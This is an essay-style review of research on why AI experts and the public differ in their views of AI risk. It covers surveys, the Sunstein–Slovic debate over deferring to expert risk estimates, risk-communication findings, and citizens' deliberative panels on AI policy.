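All the differences are statistically significant except the one for likelihood. Chinese participants expected more benefit and less risk than Germans did, but did not expect AI to achieve more. They gave risk and benefit about equal weight in their overall opinion of AI (standardised weights of −0.46 and 0.48), while Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and −0.34). The Germans in this sample saw more risk but gave it less weight than the Chinese participants did, so caring more about risk does not explain why they were more negative about AI.

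The participants were mostly young and well educated, and the researchers recruited them through personal networks, with a Chinese graduate student sharing the survey with friends, colleagues and family. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so about a dozen people in each country rated each scenario, and the results for individual scenarios mean very little. The Chinese group also included far more women than the German group. Since women are usually more wary of AI, this probably made the difference between the countries look smaller than it is.

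Larger surveys, including the World Risk Poll, show the same broad pattern. Brauner and colleagues describe a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which people in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more often excited. They also cite an earlier study by Sindermann and colleagues, which found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German participants but were not significantly less afraid of it.

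That last result suggests that Chinese participants may be more positive because they expect more from AI, not because they dread it less. The researchers point to collectivist values, but China's state-controlled media also present AI favourably, and its government has made AI a national priority. Decades of rapid economic growth may also have led people to expect new technology to improve their lives. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these influences.

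### How much of the expert–public gap is left?

Trust helps to explain which members of the public worry about AI, but distrust of AI companies cannot explain why experts are so much more positive than the public, because the two groups distrust those companies almost equally. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 55 percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. That 4-point gap is much smaller than the 39-point gap on whether AI's effect on the country would be positive.

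Gender explains only a little of the gap. About three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women and each sex had given the same answers, the share of experts expecting a positive effect would have been

(63 + 36) / 2 = 49.5 percent

instead of 56, still nearly three times the public's 17 percent. For party, the effect is harder to estimate, but it would have to be small. When the survey took place in 2024, Democrats and Republicans differed far less about AI than experts and the public did, so a panel of experts from one party would still have been unusually positive.

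Beyond dread and unfamiliarity, trust probably explains more of the differences within the public than the other factors do. It also overlaps with dread, because people who distrust those who control AI have more reason to resent their own lack of control over it. Gender makes a small, fairly consistent difference. Party affiliation adds little to predictions of general worry but helps a good deal in predicting who wants regulation. Worldviews may matter more than party, but few researchers have measured them in surveys about AI.

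No explanation could predict every answer, because people's answers are not very stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was only 0.64. If chance or passing mood caused the differences between the two answers, people's lasting opinions could explain at most about 64 percent of the variance in a single answer. Bullock and colleagues explained 46 percent of the variance for a different set of questions, which is impressive by that standard, although much of it came from using one opinion about AI to predict another.

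Almost all of this evidence is correlational, so it cannot show whether distrust causes worry or worry causes distrust. Interviewing the same people more than once could help. If distrust causes worry, people who lose confidence in AI companies between two interviews should later become more worried than people who started out equally worried but kept their confidence. The Annenberg survey kept 93 percent of its participants between interviews, which would suit it to this test, but its questions about AI did not cover trust in companies.

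## Should public concern be brought into line with expert assessment, and how?

Researchers who find a gap between experts and the public often want to close it. Brauner and colleagues, for example, write that risk communication should "better align public perception with expert evaluations". For AI, this would sometimes mean raising public concern. In the LEAP survey of 2026, experts thought a deadly AI event considerably more likely than the public did. An older dispute, mostly between American lawyers and psychologists, is about whether public opinion should follow expert opinion at all.

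### The case for following the experts

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who named probability neglect, thinks governments should generally act on expert estimates of costs and benefits. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Paul Slovic's work, he concludes that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". Governments that respond to fear spend money in the wrong places. Slovic gives an example in *The Psychology of risk*. The US Environmental Protection Agency once spent most of its budget on hazardous waste, mainly because the public was worried about it, while experts considered indoor air pollution a more serious threat to health.

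Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* describes several studies in which people barely distinguished between very different risks. In one, they would pay the same on average to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk. In another, they would pay only 20 percent more for three times as large a reduction in the chance of a serious injury (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000).

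Sunstein's best argument holds even if the public is sensible. A person can sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, because life is too short to worry about every danger of that size. But if 200 million people face the same risk, about 400 of them will die, and a regulator can compare those deaths with the cost of preventing them.

This argument works well for AI harms that happen often enough to measure, such as crashes of self-driving cars or errors by medical software. If self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, a government that keeps the cars off the road because voters fear them will let more people die.

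It works much less well for catastrophes. Sunstein makes an exception when nobody can assign a probability, where people "might do well to focus on the worst case". Under this rule, called *maximin*, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The gravest AI risks come close to this exception, because experts give probabilities for them but have no record to check those estimates against. But maximin gives little guidance if every option could end terribly. Building advanced AI might lead to extinction, but stopping might let a hostile state build it first.

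Cost-benefit analysis also gives opposite answers depending on which expert supplies the probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $500 trillion. With the concerned group's 20 percent and the sceptics' 0.12 percent from the 2023 debates, the rule's expected benefit would be

0.1 × 0.20 × 500 = $10 trillion

by the first estimate, and

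0.1 × 0.0012 × 500 = $0.06 trillion

by the second. The costs here are invented, but the difficulty is real. A government that promises to follow the experts on this question still has to choose which experts to follow.

### What a death toll leaves out

Slovic replies that risk assessments also contain value judgments, starting with the choice of what to count. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might reasonably prefer the first measure, and a miners' union the second. The same could easily happen with AI. If a chatbot's rate of serious errors per conversation halves while the number of conversations triples, the company can say the chatbot is twice as safe, although it makes 50 percent more serious errors in total.

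A count of deaths also treats a person who accepted a risk and profited from it the same as a bystander who did neither. That may be the right policy, but no measurement can show that it is. In the American survey that revealed the white male effect, 20.8 percent agreed among most respondents that society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, compared with 31.7 percent among the white men who saw the least danger in technology. Even in that group, most people did not agree that a risk is permissible just because it is small. The importance of consent is Slovic's strongest point as it applies to AI, because a better estimate of the danger would not answer someone who objects to not being asked.

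Slovic and colleagues also found that the French were at least as worried about nuclear power as Americans were, although France got about 80 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. The French saw more need for nuclear power, had more trust in the people who ran it and were more willing to leave decisions about it to experts. A government that wants the public to accept AI may therefore gain little by arguing about how dangerous it is.

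Slovic's position is weaker when it seems to excuse plain mistakes. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) sums it up in the phrase "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed", and the first half of that phrase matters as much as the second. Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes care rationally about values that experts disregard, but argues that people who ignore the probability of harm are thinking less clearly. Someone who opposes AI in hiring because applicants can't refuse it has made no factual error, but someone who opposes it because they believe it makes more mistakes than human recruiters may be wrong, which a fair test could show.

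### Disputes about values

Sunstein later expanded the argument into a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), which recommends giving more authority to expert agencies protected from political pressure. *Key Insight* (2016), a retrospective on the dispute, explains that Sunstein expected their staff to reason slowly and deliberately, whereas the public relies on quick intuition. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in *Fear of Democracy* that many disputes about risk are really about how people should live. Kahan and Slovic (2006) add in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that experts have worldviews too, and that a commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing" the public's views as faulty reasoning.

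They warn that an agency could settle a conflict of values while appearing to settle a question of fact. Suppose economists calculate that replacing translators with AI would raise national income. They could be right about every number without answering a translator who thinks that skilled work is part of a good life, or that the gains should not all go to a few companies. If the agency then describes this objection as an exaggerated fear of technology, it takes a side in a dispute about values without saying so.

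In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan and colleagues also offer what they consider the best defence of Sunstein, which is that the dry language of costs and benefits may protect the law from a divisive politics in which each group tries to have its own vision of society officially endorsed. This argument is serious in the case of AI, because people who disagree about big business, religion and the future of work might all support a requirement to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, provided nobody presents it as a victory for one side.

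So far, the cultural objection fits AI less well than it fits climate change, because Americans' opinions of AI scientists depend much less on their politics. The partisan gap in some polls from September 2026 suggests that this could change quickly. People can also disagree deeply about values without dividing by party.

### What can be calibrated

Much of this dispute goes away if we separate the questions that evidence can answer from those it can't. People can be right or wrong about how likely an event is, by what date it will happen and how much harm it will do. The event has to be specific enough for a stranger to tell whether it happened, such as "Reported cybercrime losses will exceed $25 billion in 2026" rather than "AI will be bad for society."

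Evidence cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, who may impose it or who should receive the benefits. Two people might agree that a new AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of leading to a cure for tuberculosis, and still disagree about whether to release it, without either being wrong about the odds. Polls of how worried people are about AI mix these value judgments with estimates of risk, so a high level of worry does not by itself show that the public has misjudged anything.

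The probability of extinction is also a factual matter, but nobody can check an estimate of it in time. The most we can reasonably ask is that people treat such estimates as tentative, change them when relevant evidence appears, and judge the alternatives by the same standard. Expert opinion therefore deserves a lot of weight on common, well-documented harms and considerably less on unprecedented ones. AI experts have no special authority on who may impose a risk on whom.

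### Why supplying facts often fails

Giving people reassuring statistics about a hazard, the obvious way to correct a factual mistake, often doesn't make them less concerned. Slovic gives two main reasons. The statistics may not address what worries people, such as when they show how many died last year but people are worried about next year. And people who distrust the source have little reason to believe the statistics.

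Trust is also easier to lose than to gain. News outlets report an accident at a nuclear plant but not the days when nothing goes wrong. People also find bad news more credible than good news. One study that links a chemical to cancer can outweigh many that find no link, so further research on a harmless technology may make the public more worried about it. An AI company that publishes its safety tests faces the same problem, because a single alarming result will probably attract more attention than a hundred unremarkable ones.

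Talking about a small risk can make it seem larger. Sunstein cites two studies in which people became more concerned after discussing a low-probability risk, even though most of what they heard was apparently trustworthy reassurance. He suggests that officials who want to reduce fear may do better to change the subject. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President Bush presented air travel as patriotic instead of quoting the odds. This approach might get people back on planes without giving them a more accurate idea of the danger.

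People also value certainty out of proportion to the safety it provides. They will typically pay much more to reduce a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3 percent. Developers cannot honestly promise that an AI system has zero risk, so even a large improvement in safety may do little to reassure people.

Facts seem to help more when people have something to compare them with. Sunstein notes that researchers have had some success in making people more sensitive to small probabilities with visual aids or descriptions of other risks at several points along a scale. Showing people the downsides of caution also helps. Frequent flyers, who would have to stand in the queues, were willing to accept less delay and expense than other people to make an air disaster slightly less likely. For AI, this means telling people what they would give up under a proposed restriction as well as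 what it would prevent.

### Reporting what experts think

A communicator can also tell people how many experts hold a view. The best evidence on this comes from subjects on which scientists largely agree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments on subjects such as climate change and GM food. Telling people about the scientific consensus raised their estimate of how far scientists agreed by about half a standard deviation, but their own belief in the facts by only about an eighth of one.

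Reports of disagreement can have the opposite effect. In a survey experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, even a small minority of dissenting scientists made Americans less supportive of action. This makes it harder to communicate AI risk, because an honest account of expert opinion on extinction has to report a great deal of dissent. "Experts disagree" may sound reassuring, but disagreement is not a good reason to ignore a risk. If half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and the other half at 10 percent, a person with no way of choosing between them should think it about 5 percent likely.

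The best-known attempt to report agreement on AI is the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In one survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the reasons people gave for rejecting it. About 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and about 9 percent said that people would keep AI under control, but many thought other problems were more urgent. The statement gave no probability of extinction, so a person could share its signatories' view of the danger and still disagree with their priorities.

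Communicators could say more about the concerns that experts and the public already share, such as weak regulation and inaccurate information. These are less dramatic than extinction, but people who hear only about the extinction debate may wrongly conclude that experts agree about nothing.

### Comparing one risk with another

Comparisons can make a small probability easier to grasp, but they can also insult the audience. The US National Science Foundation (1996) describes a nuclear plant manager who passes a crowd of protesters and asks whether they realise that driving to the protest was more dangerous than living with the plant. Slovic commented that both sides were somewhat right. The manager may well have been right about the numbers, but the protesters had chosen to drive, benefited from it and could stop whenever they liked. They were also shouting about their children's safety, which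 the manager's comparison did not address.

Experts are not very good at predicting which risk comparisons people will dislike. A manual for managers of chemical plants sorted comparisons by how acceptable people were likely to find them. *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Roth, Morgan and colleagues, 1990) tested the manual's examples on four groups and found no correlation between its predictions and people's judgments. The test used a single imaginary situation, so it does not prove that all comparisons are equally good, but it does suggest that communicators should test comparisons before using them.

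The most useful risk comparisons are probably between different ways of doing the same thing. Coal and nuclear power both make electricity, so someone who rejects one has a reason to know how many people the other kills. A patient could compare how often an AI system and a radiologist miss tumours. Knowing that AI is safer than skiing would not help the patient choose between them.

### Rewriting a headline

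Many misunderstandings about expert opinion come from missing definitions. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of Swedish public opinion, points out that the 2023 survey of AI researchers produced very different dates for two questions that sound like the same one. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for automating every occupation was 2116. A newspaper could accurately report either date as the year when experts expect AI to overtake people.

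The headline "Experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" has the same problem. It could be based on any of at least three surveys, and accurate headlines for them would be very different.

| Survey | A more accurate headline |
|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Risk specialists give each of 18 AI dangers an average chance of at least 10% of causing a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar harm by 2030 |
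| LEAP, 2026 | Typical expert sees 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Half of AI researchers put risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or less, but over a third say 10% or more |

The third headline is the only one that says how far the experts differed, since the two figures in the second belong to two scenarios and not two groups of experts. It still leaves out the date and the number of people, which could go in the first sentence of the article:

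In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, but the average was 16 percent because some gave much higher figures.

The share of experts whose estimates exceed some threshold, or the range that covers the middle half of estimates, shows expert disagreement much better than quotes from the most extreme experts. Field mentions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. "Experts put risk at between 0 and 99%" would be accurate but almost useless, because it reflects two people's estimates and leaves out how those of thousands of their colleagues are distributed.

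These headlines are longer and duller than the original, and fewer people would click on them. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would leave readers better informed. Researchers could show each version to a different group of readers, then ask what the experts had said, how likely the readers themselves thought a catastrophe was and how worried they felt.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

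Some campaigners think the public should hear less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) propose talking about concrete harms such as lost jobs and damage to children. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the other two work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to get people to demand regulation, which is a different goal from giving them accurate beliefs.

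In October 2025, 1,063 Americans rated 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs were rated most compelling, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk were rated least compelling.

This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. It also measures what people find compelling, not whether they later sign a petition or call a politician. The focus groups give some reason to doubt that they would, because people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the issue as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The claim that existential risk came last in every demographic group is also slightly wrong, since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

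The proposal openly relies on the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues note that reports of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may lead people to think such cases are more common than they are. They nevertheless recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be". This is probably a sound way to get attention. Sunstein likewise advises governments to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics when they want people to take a real danger seriously. But a campaign that succeeds this way will leave some people with a less accurate idea of how often the harm occurs.

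Its defenders could reply that the public's priorities are already badly calibrated, since most voters who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct don't treat AI as a leading issue. If a story about a chatbot gets them to pay attention to AI, their overall concern might move closer to what their own beliefs imply. Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that rules introduced because of everyday harms, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, would help prevent catastrophes. They admit that the effort could lead to age limits for chatbots and go no further.

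People who join a campaign to protect children may feel misled if they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction. Campaigners may also have less need to choose between the two subjects than the proposal implies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

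Campaigners who do talk about extinction can have the same trouble with accuracy. Kestin and Soares found that after the Harvard talk, even people whose estimates had not changed were more confident in them. Campaigners might welcome that added confidence, but it does not make anyone better calibrated.

### Citizens' panels

Panels of ordinary people give the public a say without relying on first impressions. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, let people discuss the subject in small groups and question specialists, and then survey them again. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on AI in decisions about work, housing and health care. It compared them with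 control groups of 273 and 67 people to separate the effect of the discussions from that of news events. The Colorado group was so small that a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

In an earlier forum, which Stanford organised with Meta, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that people who had used chatbots and people who had not began with different opinions and generally moved towards each other. Non-users, for example, were at first much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Opinions of AI itself changed less. In Brazil, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 77.6 percent before the discussions to 81.7 percent afterwards.

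Two groups may converge because they learned from each other, or because they read the same briefing and wanted to get along, and it is hard to tell which from the surveys. The survey questions were also mainly about rules and preferences, not the probability of events that could be checked later, so the answers don't show whether discussion makes people better calibrated. This matters less because panels are most useful for questions that evidence can't settle, such as which risks a community is willing to accept.

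The questions organisers choose can limit which views participants are able to express. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which involved several other technology companies and 503 people in India and the United States, asked how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not release such agents yet would have struggled to say so in answer to either question.

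Public bodies can ask broader questions. Snohomish County in Washington State invited 40 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends deciding how its government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they put in more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental impact of data centres as well as the ways AI could improve services, so they had to weigh harms against benefits, which most polls don't require.

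Snohomish County's discussions informed the forty residents who took part, but not the rest of the county. The residents' conclusions may also have no effect. Leighninger (2026), in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, observes that technically excellent panels often produce thoughtful recommendations that don't change policy, while more modest panels sometimes do change it. The county did at least ask about its own use of AI, which its officials can change.
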